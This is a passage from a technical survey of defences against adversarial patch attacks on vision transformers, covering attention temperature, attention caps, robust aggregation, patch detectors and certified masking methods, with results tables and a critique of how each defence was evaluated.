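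This evidence is stronger than the results of the AAS attack because the scaling factors are part of the finished model, so AutoAttack tests the same function that someone would use. The improvement is also much larger than the variation between training runs. Three runs of TRADES with scaling had a standard deviation of 0.16 points under AutoAttack. Combining the method with four other training recipes gave smaller gains of between 1.3 and 1.8 points.

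The cause of the gain is less certain. Jain and Dutta argue that avoiding underflow produces stronger attacks during training. Tramèr and colleagues had warned that a model trained against a weak attack will not resist a stronger one. But changing the factors every few epochs also disturbs the network, which might help by itself. Training with random factors of the same size would distinguish between these explanations.

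The method trains against faint changes to the whole image, so its benefit may not extend to adversarial patches. In a review of defences, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that one limitation of adversarial training is that robustness to one kind of attack does not transfer to others.

### The one test with patches

Jain and Dutta did test patches, but only with the AAS attack. They used a normally trained ViT-B/16 with 83.64% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes and let the attacker change one square of 8 by 8 pixels. The results, as robust accuracy in percent, were:

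| Patch attack | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Patch-Fool | 71.36 | 69.12 |
| Attack used by Gu and colleagues | 74.98 | 70.52 |

Smoother attention therefore went with lower robustness to patches in Jain and Dutta's test, whereas Gu and colleagues reported that it raised robustness. Both results could be correct, because smoothing may help when it is mild and hurt when it disturbs the network more. Gu and colleagues used temperatures up to 1.3, while the learned factors allow temperatures up to 10 million. Jain and Dutta also don't report the rescaled network's clean accuracy in this test, so part of the drop may come from mistakes the network would make without a patch.

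The adversarial patches were also small. An 8-by-8 square covers only a quarter of the pixels in the image patch behind a token. Lovisotto and colleagues found that shrinking the adversarial patch from 16 by 16 pixels to 8 by 8 raised robust accuracy from 0.1% to 50.1% on ViT-B and from 13.1% to 65.3% on DeiT-B, even when the attack included their attention term. A test with full-sized patches might give a different result.

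Smoothed Attention should reduce underflow and so give the attacker better gradients. Dividing the scores by 1.3 shrinks a gap of 120 to 92, which is below the threshold for underflow in 32-bit arithmetic. If Smoothed Attention looks more robust than it is, the more likely reasons are that it was tested with patches made before the temperature change or that the attack makes poor use of the attention weights. Anyone claiming that *sharper* attention improves robustness would first need to rule out underflow.

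### What a fair test requires

The softmax is differentiable at every temperature, so an attacker can include the new temperature in the attack. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the complete defence and making the attack more complex only when a simple one fails. For Smoothed Attention, this means optimising a new patch at each temperature and computing its gradient through the altered softmax. If researchers only reuse patches made at T = 1, they measure how well the defence disrupts an attacker who doesn't know about it.

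The old patches are still useful as a second test. The smoothed and original networks have the same weights, so many patches should work on both. If a patch optimized against the original network fools the smoothed one on an image where the direct attack failed, the direct attack missed a patch that works.

Researchers should also try adding an objective that rewards high attention scores before the softmax, since optimising the ordinary classification loss alone can neglect the attention weights. They should keep the classification loss because a patch can attract all the attention without changing the predicted class, and Tramèr and colleagues warn against objectives that an attacker can maximise without causing an error. If the gradients are still weak, BPDA can replace them with smoother ones. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA works even on a network that is already differentiable.

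A gradient-free attack is another check. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), such attacks should almost always do worse than gradient-based ones, both on average and on individual images. If they do better, that is strong evidence of gradient masking.

However, a gradient attack that beats random search may still be weak. On ViT-B, Lovisotto and colleagues' plain gradient attack did better than the random search they tried, but adding momentum and the attention term made it much stronger.

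The tests should also cover several patch positions, since smoothing may help at some and hurt at others. They should include corrupted patches at every temperature too, since smoothing may make the network less able to discount them.

The table compares these requirements with what Gu and colleagues report for Smoothed Attention.

| Test | Smoothed Attention |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Passed, with little loss at temperatures up to 1.3 |
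| Ordinary patch attack | Lower fooling rate, but unclear whether they made new patches at each temperature |
| Objective on scores before the softmax | Not reported |
| Gradient-free attack | Not reported |
| Patches from the unaltered model | Not reported as a separate test |
| Comparison of patch positions | Reported only for unaltered models |
| Corrupted patches | Reported only for unaltered models |

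Smoothed Attention has clearly passed only the clean accuracy test, though it has not failed any of the others. Jain and Dutta's patch experiment is the closest to a failure, but it used learned scaling factors instead of the temperatures Gu and colleagues proposed.

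## Limiting what a single patch can contribute

A higher attention temperature makes it harder for an adversarial patch to take most of the attention weight, but an attacker who raises the patch's attention score far enough still succeeds. Guo and colleagues' diversification loss similarly discourages concentrated attention during training but doesn't rule it out afterwards. A cap on the attention weight, by contrast, limits each token's weight no matter how high its score is.

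### A cap built into the softmax

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, designed such a cap for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a category to every pixel of an image. Their Robust Attention Mechanism has two parts. Max Attention Suppression squeezes the attention scores into a fixed range before the softmax:

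A′ = ½ · ( A / (1 + |A|) + 1 ) · log( (N − 1) · c / (1 − c) )

M = softmax(A′)

Here A is an attention score, N is the number of tokens, M holds the resulting attention weights and c is the cap. The fraction A / (1 + |A|) lies between −1 and 1, so A′ lies between 0 and the logarithm. A token's weight reaches its maximum, exactly c, when its A′ is at the top of that range and every other token's is at the bottom.

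With 197 tokens and c = 0.3, the squeezed scores range from 0 to 4.43. If an adversarial patch scores 10 and all other tokens score 0, the patch's weight is 3.7% under the cap, compared with 5.9% for ordinary attention at a temperature of 4. If the attacker doubles the score to 20, the weight rises to 4.0% under the cap, compared with 43% at a temperature of 4. The patch could reach a weight of 30% under the cap only if the other tokens had very negative scores.

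The cap also flattens attention on clean images, since a useful patch that scores 10 gets the same 3.7%. A network can partly compensate by learning larger differences between scores, so it makes sense to train with the cap in place, as Yuan and colleagues do.

The second part, Random Attention Dropout, sets each attention weight to zero with probability p before the weights multiply the values:

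M′ = dropout(M, p), y = M′V

Networks often use dropout during training, but here it stays on at test time so that it sometimes removes the adversarial patch. However, it drops each attention weight independently. With p = 0.5, a patch dropped for one query still reaches about half of the others, and the random selection is repeated in every head and layer. Most software also divides the surviving weights by 1 − p to keep their expected total the same. If Yuan and colleagues' version does this, a surviving weight of 0.3 becomes 0.6, and the cap no longer holds exactly.

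### Accuracy with and without the cap

The main tests used ADE20K, a dataset with 150 categories and 2,000 validation images. The attacker optimised a 150-by-150-pixel patch in a corner of each image for 400 steps, usually with a method called DAG. The attacker tried to make the model either replace every category in the image with one that doesn't appear in it (the "Permute" attack) or output stripes of absent categories (the "Strip" attack).

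The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each category, it divides the area that both labellings assign to it by the area that at least one of them does, then averages the results over the categories. Yuan and colleagues compare the prediction with the true labels on clean images, where a higher score is better, and with the attacker's target under attack, where a lower score is better.

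Models without attention rarely produced the attacker's target labelling. Under the Permute attack, the match with the target was 7.0% for a ResNet-101 and 9.6% for PoolFormer, which keeps a transformer's general layout but replaces attention with pooling. The match was 40.4% for a ResNet-50 with global attention added and 79.2% for a model built on DeiT. These models differ in other ways, but the ResNet-50 result suggests that global attention can make even a convolutional network vulnerable.

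The next table shows what each part of the mechanism contributed on SegFormer, a segmentation transformer, with c = 0.3 and p = 0.5.

| Cap | Dropout | Clean mIoU | Match with target, Permute | Match with target, Strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 48.25 | 49.32 | 40.01 |
| No | Yes | 48.37 | 46.77 | 37.83 |
| Yes | No | 48.10 | 34.11 | 23.36 |
| Yes | Yes | 48.30 | 33.72 | 22.63 |

The cap accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the match. Dropout alone lowers the match by about two points, and adding it to the cap lowers the match by less than one more. When Yuan and colleagues applied dropout before the cap instead of after it, the match under Permute rose from 33.7% to 45.6%.

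They also compared the full mechanism with a higher attention temperature, adapting the method of Gu and colleagues to segmentation. These are the results under Permute:

| Model (backbone) | Clean, ordinary | Clean, temperature | Clean, cap and dropout | Match, ordinary | Match, temperature | Match, cap and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal (ResNet-50) | 42.06 | 41.94 | 42.04 | 40.42 | 32.02 | 14.59 |
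| Segmenter (ViT) | 49.66 | 44.83 | 49.11 | 70.41 | 57.01 | 53.76 |
| UPerNet (DeiT) | 45.37 | 44.14 | 44.65 | 79.16 | 75.09 | 51.70 |
| SeMask (Swin) | 49.35 | 45.86 | 48.64 | 30.60 | 22.48 | 18.30 |
| UPerNet (Swin) | 47.56 | 47.38 | 46.81 | 22.75 | 18.04 | 14.31 |

The cap and dropout protected every model better than the temperature did, and lowered clean mIoU by less than one point. The temperature lowered it by up to 4.8 points, a worse tradeoff than Gu and colleagues reported for classifiers. But Yuan and colleagues used a single preset temperature, and another value might do better.

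Measuring how closely the output matches the attacker's target makes the defence look stronger than it is, because a model can miss the target and still be wrong. Outside the patch, SegFormer labelled 82.1% of the pixels correctly on clean images but only 7.6% under the Permute attack. The cap and dropout raised this to 13.9%. The two Swin models did better with the defence, at 45% and 49%, but they had already scored 35% and 42% without it. In an untargeted attack on street scenes, with a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, the defence raised SegFormer's mIoU with the true labels from 23.6 to 32.7, far below the 78.0 it reached on clean images. A form of adversarial training that took about three times as long to run reached 32.9, and combining the two reached 33.5.

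### How hard the attackers tried

Yuan and colleagues tested ten attacks, including two adaptive ones designed against their own defence. One rewards high variance in the attention weights, and the other rewards attention weight on the patch. Both were weaker than the plain attack in most cases, so they provide little evidence of how robust the defence is. On the defended UPerNet with DeiT, for example, they achieved a match of 37.1% and 39.1% under Permute, while plain DAG achieved 51.7%.

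The likely reason is that both attacks target the attention weights after the softmax, where gradients are often tiny. The cap, A / (1 + |A|), shrinks them further because its slope is 1 / (1 + |A|)², which at a score of 10 is 1/121 of its value at 0. The attention term of Lovisotto and colleagues acts on the raw scores, before the cap is applied, and it did better, with a match of 57.0%. AutoAttack did best, with 60.4%.

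The defence still helped against both of these stronger attacks, which achieved 80.9% and 84.5% on the undefended model. Flat gradients therefore don't explain the whole gain, but a better adaptive attack might well shrink it, such as BPDA using gradients from a version of the network without the squeeze.

Dropout needs its own test because an attacker facing a random defence should average the gradient over many random draws. Yuan and colleagues included an attack that averages over random changes such as rotations and added noise. Averaging over the dropout would be more direct, but it probably wouldn't change the result much because dropout adds so little to the cap.

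*Defending against Universal Patch Attacks by Restricting Token Attention in Vision Transformers* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also restricts the attention matrix, in this case for image classification. Universal patches produce long token vectors that attract abnormal attention, which the restriction is designed to limit. The paper reports that the restriction made vision transformers more robust to white-box universal patches on ImageNet and kept clean accuracy satisfactory. Universal patches are easier to defend against than patches made for a single photograph. An attacker who knew about the restriction could also look for a patch that causes errors without attracting as much attention.

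### Several tokens at once

A cap on each token doesn't cap the total weight of several tokens. Suppose no token can have more than 5% of a query's attention weight. An adversarial patch of 32 by 32 pixels, lined up with the grid, fills four tokens, and together they can hold 4 × 0.05 = 20% of the weight. A patch that fills 20 tokens can hold all of it. (Under Max Attention Suppression the four tokens get at most 17.6%, because they also compete with each other.)

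An attacker can also succeed without one large patch. In *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021) found transformers vulnerable even when the attacker changed only a very small number of chosen tokens. ResNets and MLP-Mixer were consistently more robust.

The cap guarantees almost nothing against the patches in Yuan and colleagues' tests. A corner patch of 150 by 150 pixels completely fills 81 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. With a cap of 0.3, the individual limits of just four tokens add up to more than 1. In a 512 by 512 pixel image, which has 1,024 such squares, the 81 tokens could together hold up to 97% of the attention weight under Max Attention Suppression. Even if all the clean tokens scored 0, this combined limit would be 64%.

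The measured gain must therefore come from something other than the guarantee. Perhaps the squeeze flattens attention enough that the attacker cannot easily overcome it, or perhaps training with it makes the network rely less on distant tokens. The gain shrinks as the patch grows, which is expected if the number of tokens matters. On SegFormer, the defence lowered the match with the target from 31.7% to 13.7% for a patch 100 pixels wide, but only from 55.6% to 42.7% for one 175 pixels wide.

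A lower cap would help, but it would also make attention less selective. With a 5% cap, the class token has to spread its attention over at least 20 tokens, even when the object fills only six. With 197 tokens, the lowest possible cap is about 0.5%, which makes all the weights equal, so attention no longer selects anything. Yuan and colleagues saw this trade-off when they tried caps from 0.2 to 0.6. Robustness improved as they lowered the cap to 0.3, then got worse below that.

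A designer could instead cap the total weight of each region of the image. This would limit the influence of a patch of known size, but the cap would have to apply to every region that might contain the patch, including the one containing the object.

### Damage through the value

A cap on attention weight limits how much a patch's value counts, but not how large that value can be. Suppose every clean token supplies 1 unit of evidence for the correct class. If the patch has 90% of the weight, a value of −0.11 is enough to cancel all the evidence. If a cap holds the patch to 5%, the attacker needs a value of −19. If the patch covers four tokens, each capped at 5%, it can hold 20% of the weight, and a value of −4 in each token is enough.

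Whether an attacker can produce such values depends on the network. Vision transformers normalise each token before computing its value, which keeps the value from growing without limit. But the cap on the weights applies to each layer separately. After one layer, every token may contain a little of the attacker's content, and the next layer mixes these tokens as if they were clean. Lovisotto and colleagues also found that the gradients ordinary attacks follow act mostly through the values, so capping the weights makes these attacks less effective but does not prevent them.

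In *Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention*, Mu and Wagner (2021) replace the weighted average in self-attention with an aggregation that is less sensitive to outliers. A simple example is the weighted median, though they may use a different one. The weighted median is the value at which the running total of the weights reaches half when the values are sorted.

Suppose clean tokens with values between 0.5 and 1.5 have 80% of the weight, and adversarial tokens with a value of −100 have 20%. If the clean values average 1, the weighted average is 0.8 − 20 = −19.2. The weighted median is still between 0.5 and 1.5, and it would be the same if the attacker chose −1,000,000.

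The median fails once the patch holds more than half the weight, because the median is then the patch's value. A cap and robust aggregation therefore complement each other, since the cap keeps the attacker's share below half and the aggregation makes a minority share nearly harmless. Robust aggregation can also reduce accuracy on clean images, because the tokens of a small object that fills only a few patches are outliers too, and a median may discard them. A network trained with weighted averages would probably need retraining to use robust aggregation.

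### Treating an unusual key as an outlier

Statisticians have long had methods for averaging data that contain a few bad points. *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) applies some of them to the keys. If all keys have the same length, softmax attention is equivalent to a standard regression method that estimates a value at the query from the values at nearby keys. That method relies on an estimate of how densely the keys fill each region, and a few outlying keys can distort this estimate.

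Han and colleagues give each token an extra factor ω, which is smaller for outliers. With k(q, kⱼ) for the closeness of a query and a key, the output is

h = Σⱼ vⱼ ωⱼ k(q, kⱼ) / Σⱼ ω′ⱼ k(q, kⱼ)

The factors ω in the numerator depend on both keys and values, while the factors ω′ in the denominator depend only on keys. A token can therefore lose influence because its value is unusual, which a cap on attention weights doesn't do. The SPKDE version finds the factors by solving an optimisation problem in every attention layer. This is so slow that Han and colleagues left SPKDE out of their speed comparison.

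Han and colleagues' alternative, median-of-means, needs less computation. It draws several random subsets of the tokens, computes the total closeness to the query in each, and uses only the subset with the median total. This would reliably exclude an adversarial patch only if most subsets missed it. But any given token would appear in more than half of the subsets if each were 80% as long as the full sequence, the size they used for text.

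Outlier weighting could work against a single patch, since a key that moves away from the other keys and towards the queries is an outlier. But several adversarial tokens with similar keys would form their own cluster and look less unusual. Han and colleagues didn't test patches, so this is a guess.

Nielsen, Teo and colleagues (2024), in *Elliptical Attention*, change the attention score instead. Elliptical attention multiplies each term of the dot product by a factor between 0 and 1:

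score = Σᵢ mᵢ qᵢ kᵢ / √d

The factor mᵢ depends on how much entry i of the value vectors changes, on average, from one layer to the next, and the largest factor is always 1. Entries that change little have less weight in the score, so noise in them does less harm. If every factor were 1/T, elliptical attention would be equivalent to using an attention temperature of T, so it in effect gives each entry its own temperature. Like a temperature, it doesn't cap the score, and an attacker can still raise the score as far as before through entries with a factor near 1.

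Both groups trained the same small vision transformer (5.7 million parameters) from scratch on ImageNet and attacked it by changing each pixel by at most one brightness step. The table shows accuracy in percent. The SPSA attack estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

| Attention | Clean | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.23 | 41.84 | 48.34 |
| SPKDE | 73.22 | 44.51 | 52.64 |
| Median-of-means | 71.94 | 43.78 | 49.38 |
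| Elliptical | 72.36 | 44.96 | 56.55 |

None of the changes lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.3 points. SPKDE also reduced the corruption error on ImageNet-C from 71.1 to 68.3. A method that gives less weight to unusual tokens may therefore help with natural damage, where a higher temperature risks giving damaged patches more weight.

The gains under attack are small and shrink in harder tests. Elliptical attention beat ordinary attention by 8.2 points under SPSA and 3.1 under PGD, but by only 1.4 under AutoAttack, where its accuracy was 27.5%. Nielsen and colleagues, like Han and colleagues, used standard attacks whose objectives did not specifically target the new attention.

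An adversarial patch may work without receiving the highest attention in the image. In *Adversarial Decoys*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026) added a second patch designed only to attract attention. The original patch kept much of its effect even though the highest attention scores moved elsewhere.

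## Finding, removing or masking the patch, and what can be proved

Caps and robust averages limit every token, even when the image has no adversarial patch. Other defences don't change the attention formula and act only on suspicious tokens. Detectors look for tokens that behave unusually, so an attacker may be able to evade them with a patch whose tokens behave more normally. Masking methods don't rely on unusual behaviour, because they cover every position where a patch could be. This makes it possible to prove that no patch of a given size will succeed.

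### Detecting the patch inside the network

Liu and colleagues observed that adversarial patches are active in only a few layers, and they built a detector based on this. According to *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024), the detector finds image patches with high attention scores in the middle layers, where adversarial patches usually become active, and masks them in the input. Liu and colleagues report that it detects more than 95% of adversarial patches. These patches cover 1% to 3% of the image and can reduce an undefended model's accuracy to 0%.

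An attacker who knows about this detector could try to keep the patch's scores low in those layers, or add a decoy patch like the one Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tested.

ViTGuard checks whether attention changes when part of the image is replaced with a plausible guess, rather than looking for high attention. A masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in missing parts of images, hides random patches and reconstructs them from the rest. The vision transformer then processes both the original and the reconstructed image. One detector measures the distance between the two attention maps in a chosen layer, and another measures the distance between the two class tokens. If a distance exceeds its threshold, that detector flags the image. Sun and colleagues set the thresholds to give false alarms on 1% or 5% of normal images.

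They tested nine attacks, including Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool, on three datasets of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet). The better of the two detectors almost always ranked attacked images above normal ones. They found that the last layers, which detectors for convolutional networks commonly use, are not necessarily the best choice for vision transformers. This fits Lovisotto and colleagues' finding that some successful patches barely change attention in the last layer.

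The main tests assume that the attacker does not try to evade the detector, ViTGuard. Sun and colleagues also designed an attack that does, and report that ViTGuard remained robust. ViTGuard only detects attacks, so a separate method has to classify the image.

### Altering suspicious tokens

*STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) is a training-free method that changes suspicious tokens so that the network can still classify the image. It uses a softmax to turn each token's entries into a probability distribution, then measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that distribution and the average one at the same position in clean images. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The method then applies a random sequence of up to three transformations to the tokens with the highest divergence, usually two to eight of them. These transformations limit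 the length of a token's vector, shrink the vector towards a fixed point, or replace its entries with their softmax.

On ImageNet, a 40-by-40-pixel universal patch reduced a ViT-B/16's accuracy from 80.5% to 3.6%, and STRAP-ViT restored it to 78.8%. On clean images, the defence lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The choice of two tokens is surprising because they represent 512 pixels, less than a third of such a patch. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that changing half of the patch, or sometimes less, is enough.

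They also tried an attacker who knows the defence, keeps the patch's divergence below the highest value in the clean image, and optimises the patch to survive all three transformations. Accuracy then fell by up to 15% from the clean baseline, much more than with the ordinary patch. Some of the other results are unreliable. One reported accuracy is 100.3%, and the figures for two, three and four simultaneous patches are identical to those for a single patch from a different attack.

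### Filtering several patches

*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) cleans the image before it reaches the transformer. Its filter replaces each pixel with a weighted median of the colours around it. Neighbours count more if they are close, have a similar colour or lie in an area with high attention. The filter does this in windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and blends the three results, favouring the window whose pixels are most alike. The filtered image then goes to a smoothed vision transformer, which classifies many narrow strips and combines the predictions by vote.

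The tests placed one to four patches in the corners of ImageNet photographs. The table shows robust accuracy in percent.

| Patches | Filtered-ViT | Smoothed vision transformer alone |
|---|---|---|
| One, 1% of the image | 53.2 | 43.8 |
| Four, 1% each | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| One, 4% of the image | 36.7 | 35.3 |

The filter adds 15 points against four small patches but only 1.4 against one large patch of the same total area. The window size probably explains this. A patch that covers 4% of the image is about 45 pixels wide, so most 7-pixel windows inside it contain only the attacker's pixels, and the attacker still controls their median. Even a 1% patch is 22 pixels wide, so the filter may blur its pattern but can't remove it.

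Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.1% in the one-patch test to 79.8% in the four-patch test, although clean images contain no patches. Khanal and colleagues don't explain this, and they report no attack aimed at the filter. An attacker could optimise the patch through the filter, and Tramèr and colleagues recommend testing any defence against this kind of tailored attack.

### A certificate, step by step

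Huang, Ma and Li (2023), in *PatchCensor*, avoid the problem of finding the patch by testing every possible position. Suppose an attacker may change any square of 32 by 32 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. If the square lines up with the model's grid, it fills 2 by 2 image patches, but otherwise it can touch 3 by 3. In general, an adversarial patch w pixels wide can touch at most

N = ⌈w / 16⌉ + 1

image patches in each direction, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A mask of 3 by 3 image patches is therefore large enough. It fits into the 14-by-14 grid in 12 × 12 = 144 positions, and at least one of these covers the adversarial patch completely.

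PatchCensor masks tokens by stopping all other tokens from attending to them. The attention weights on the masked tokens are exactly 0, so the masked pixels cannot affect the prediction, whereas a cap on the weights would leave the attacker some influence.

The network makes one prediction without a mask and 144 with one. If all 145 agree, PatchCensor marks the prediction as verified, and otherwise it raises a warning. The proof has three steps:

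1. Suppose a clean image is verified as "dog", so the network predicts "dog" under every mask.
2. The attacker adds a patch. One mask covers it completely, and under that mask the network uses exactly the same information as before, so it still predicts "dog".
3. If all 145 predictions for the attacked image agree, they must all be "dog", because one of them is. If they don't agree, PatchCensor raises a warning.

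In symbols, if x is the clean image, x′ the attacked one and fⱼ the prediction under the mask that covers the patch, then an attacked image that passes the test must satisfy

f(x′) = fⱼ(x′) = fⱼ(x) = f(x)

The proof does not depend on what the patch looks like, how much attention it attracts or what the attacker knows. It therefore holds against adaptive attacks and against natural damage of the same size, such as dirt on part of a lens.

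### Tolerance of missing patches

The proof applies only to images that pass the test when clean, so few images can be certified for a network that often changes its prediction when part of the image is missing. Huang and colleagues compared a vision transformer with a ResNet-50, using the same number of masks and no extra training. Their clean accuracy on ImageNet was almost the same, at 81.8% for the transformer and 80.6% for the ResNet-50. The table shows certified accuracy, which here means the percentage of clean images that are both verified and correctly classified.

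| Largest patch, share of image | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 72.0 | 62.7 |
| 2% | 67.2 | 56.0 |
| 8.2% | 56.4 | 42.9 |
| 25% | 37.1 | 24.1 |

The transformer leads by 9 to 14 points at every patch size. Naseer and colleagues had seen the same tolerance in their occlusion experiments, and here it leads directly to certificates. Fine-tuning on images with missing patches raised the transformer's result to 69.4% for a 2% patch and 45.6% for a 25% patch.

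Training can also give convolutional networks this tolerance. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied a related masking defence to two convolutional networks. Against patches covering 2.4% of the image, the defence certified 1.7% and 4.8% of the images when the networks were trained normally, and 53.5% and 60.0% when they were trained with masks. Clean accuracy under the defence fell by only 0.6 and 2.4 points. The proof and the masks were the same in both cases, so the gain came from making the networks less sensitive to missing regions.

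### What a verified prediction means

PatchCensor provides certified detection. If a clean image passes its test, it guarantees that an attack on that image will either leave the prediction unchanged or trigger a warning. It does not recover the right label after a warning, and it raises false alarms. With the masks for a 2% patch, 26.5% of clean ImageNet images failed the test.

A verified prediction can still be wrong. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a network made 122 predictions for a clean photograph of a mud turtle, 69 of them "mud turtle" and 53 "terrapin". PatchCensor raised a warning because the predictions disagreed. After an attacker added a patch, all 122 predictions were "terrapin", and PatchCensor verified the wrong label.

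This doesn't contradict the proof, because the clean image was never verified. But someone who sees only the attacked image can't know whether the clean one was verified. The 67.2% is therefore the share of clean images that are protected, not the probability that a suspicious image is safe once it passes, so Huang and colleagues describe their guarantee as statistical. They argue that warnings are still useful when there is a fallback, such as a driver who can take over from a driving assistant.

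### Recovering the right label by vote

Certified recovery is a stronger guarantee. It means that the system will still return the right label for the attacked image. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) achieves this with a vote. For each vote, the network classifies the image with everything hidden except a vertical strip 19 pixels wide. A strip can start at any of the 224 columns, wrapping around at the edge, so there are 224 votes.

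An adversarial patch m pixels wide can touch at most Δ = m + 19 − 1 strips, which is 50 for a 32-pixel patch. In the worst case, the attacker moves all 50 votes from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 100. The patch therefore cannot change the result if the winner leads by more than 2Δ = 100 votes. For example, if "dog" has 160 votes and "cat" has 50, the attacker can at most change the count to 110 against 100, and "dog" still wins.

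The difficulty is that each vote is based on less than a tenth of the image. The next table compares smoothed models that Salman and colleagues trained on such strips. It gives certified accuracy for a 32-pixel patch and time for 1,024 images.

| Smoothed model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
| ViT-S | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s |
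| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 s |
| ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |

The transformers are faster because they can drop tokens whose pixels are all hidden. A 19-pixel strip touches two or three columns of the grid, so at most 42 of the 196 patch tokens contain any visible pixels. The model adds the position embeddings before dropping the hidden tokens, so the remaining tokens keep their position information. With 42 tokens, the feed-forward steps need about 21% of the usual computation, and the comparisons between tokens need less than 5%. A ResNet has to process the whole image, including the hidden part.

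ViT-S was up to 12 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50 on the strips themselves, probably for a similar reason. Self-attention can combine the whole strip at once, while a convolutional network mixes the visible pixels with the blank area around them.

Salman and colleagues also used only every tenth strip, which cut ViT-B's time to 3.2 seconds and its certified accuracy to 36.9%. An ordinary ResNet-50 takes 0.67 seconds for the same images.

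Strips work poorly when the object is small, because few strips contain enough of it. Huang and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 20 pixels and padded the edges. An older version of the strip method, built on a ResNet, fell from 51.9% certified accuracy to 1.0%. PatchCensor fell only from 88.9% to 66.6%, although it had the easier task of detection.

### Recovery with two masks

PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) recovers the label while keeping most of the image visible. It certifies a clean image if the network predicts the right class under every pair of masks. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) summarises why this is enough.

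Suppose a patch makes the network classify a dog as a toaster. When one mask covers the patch, the prediction returns to "dog". It stays "dog" under any second mask, because the network classified the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Now suppose another mask misses the patch and the network predicts "lamp". That prediction changes to "dog" when the second mask covers the patch. PatchCleanser looks for a changed prediction that stays the same under every second mask, and only the correct class can meet that condition.

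Testing pairs takes a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of masks. In the traffic sign experiment, each image needed 666 passes through the network.

Another limitation is that the certificate shows only which clean images are protected, while a system in use receives images that may already contain a patch. If the patch has changed the prediction, the mask that covers the patch changes it back, so the image fails any test that requires all predictions to agree. MRCert addresses this by testing up to four masks at once and treating clean and attacked inputs differently. In a test based on 500 ImageNet photographs, it certified the right label for 35.1% of the images that a 16-pixel patch had caused the network to misclassify, and for 24.8% with 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, certified none in either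 case.

### Current certified accuracies

The next table lists ImageNet results for one patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. All the methods use vision transformers. Zhou and colleagues report the times in hours, which are for checking all 50,000 validation images on one graphics card.

| Method | Promise | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCensor, fine-tuned | Detection | 82.7% | 69.4% | 145 passes per image |
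| PatchCleanser | Recovery | 83.9% | 62.1% | 38 to 40 hours |
| PatchCURE | Recovery | 81.4% | 53.4% | – |
| CrossCert's smoothing method | Recovery | 71.4% | 41.2% | 41 hours |
| MRCert | Recovery, including for attacked inputs | 81.3% | 39.5% | 34 hours |
| Smoothed ViT-B | Recovery | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s per 1,024 images |

MRCert's 34 hours works out to about 2.4 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car but acceptable for checking uploaded photographs. Its certified accuracy is lower than PatchCURE's because an image must keep its prediction under three masks at once instead of two. The gap narrows with a 16-pixel patch, where MRCert certifies 57.8% and PatchCURE 63.5%.

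*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher 75.5% for recovery, and is also the source of the PatchCleanser accuracies in the table. CertMask uses a single round of masks, arranged so that exactly k of them cover each possible patch. If the predictions disagree and one class appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most common class.

The theorems in *CertMask* prove how many masks are needed to cover every patch k times, but not that the vote returns the right class. Suppose k is 6 and the true class is "dog". Six masks hide the patch and give "dog". The patch stays at least partly visible under all the others, so a proof must assume the attacker can choose those predictions. The attacker could produce one more "dog" and exactly six "toasters", with no other class appearing six times. "Dog" would then appear seven times, and the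 rule would return "toaster".

This may be hard for an attacker to do in practice, but a certificate has to rule it out. The 75.5% is therefore probably closer to a detection result, and PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure for recovery. Training designed for the masks might raise that figure.

CertMask's computation grows linearly with the number of masks, but it can need many masks. Lyu and colleagues used 48-pixel masks for a 32-pixel patch. Their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 passes for sixfold coverage with these masks, more than the 666 in the traffic sign experiment.

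Certified accuracy also looks misleadingly low beside accuracy under a particular attack, because it is a lower limit for every possible patch of the stated size. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare STRAP-ViT's 78.8% accuracy under one attack with PatchCleanser's certified accuracy of 62.1%. PatchCleanser should score at least 62.1% under a given attack and may do much better.

### One patch of known size and shape

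All the certificates in the table assume a single patch, and the defender has to choose its maximum size in advance. The patch can be anywhere in the image and contain any pixels. PatchCensor's 3-by-3 mask also works for irregular shapes, as long as they fit inside a 32-by-32 square.

An adversarial patch's shape matters as much as its area. A patch of 8 by 128 pixels has the same area as one of 32 by 32, but it can touch 2 by 9 image patches, so no 3-by-3 mask covers it. The strip method is limited by the adversarial patch's width. A patch 32 pixels wide can be as tall as the image without touching any more strips, but the method can't certify anything against a one-pixel-high line across the image, which touches all 224 strips while covering less than 0.5% of the image.

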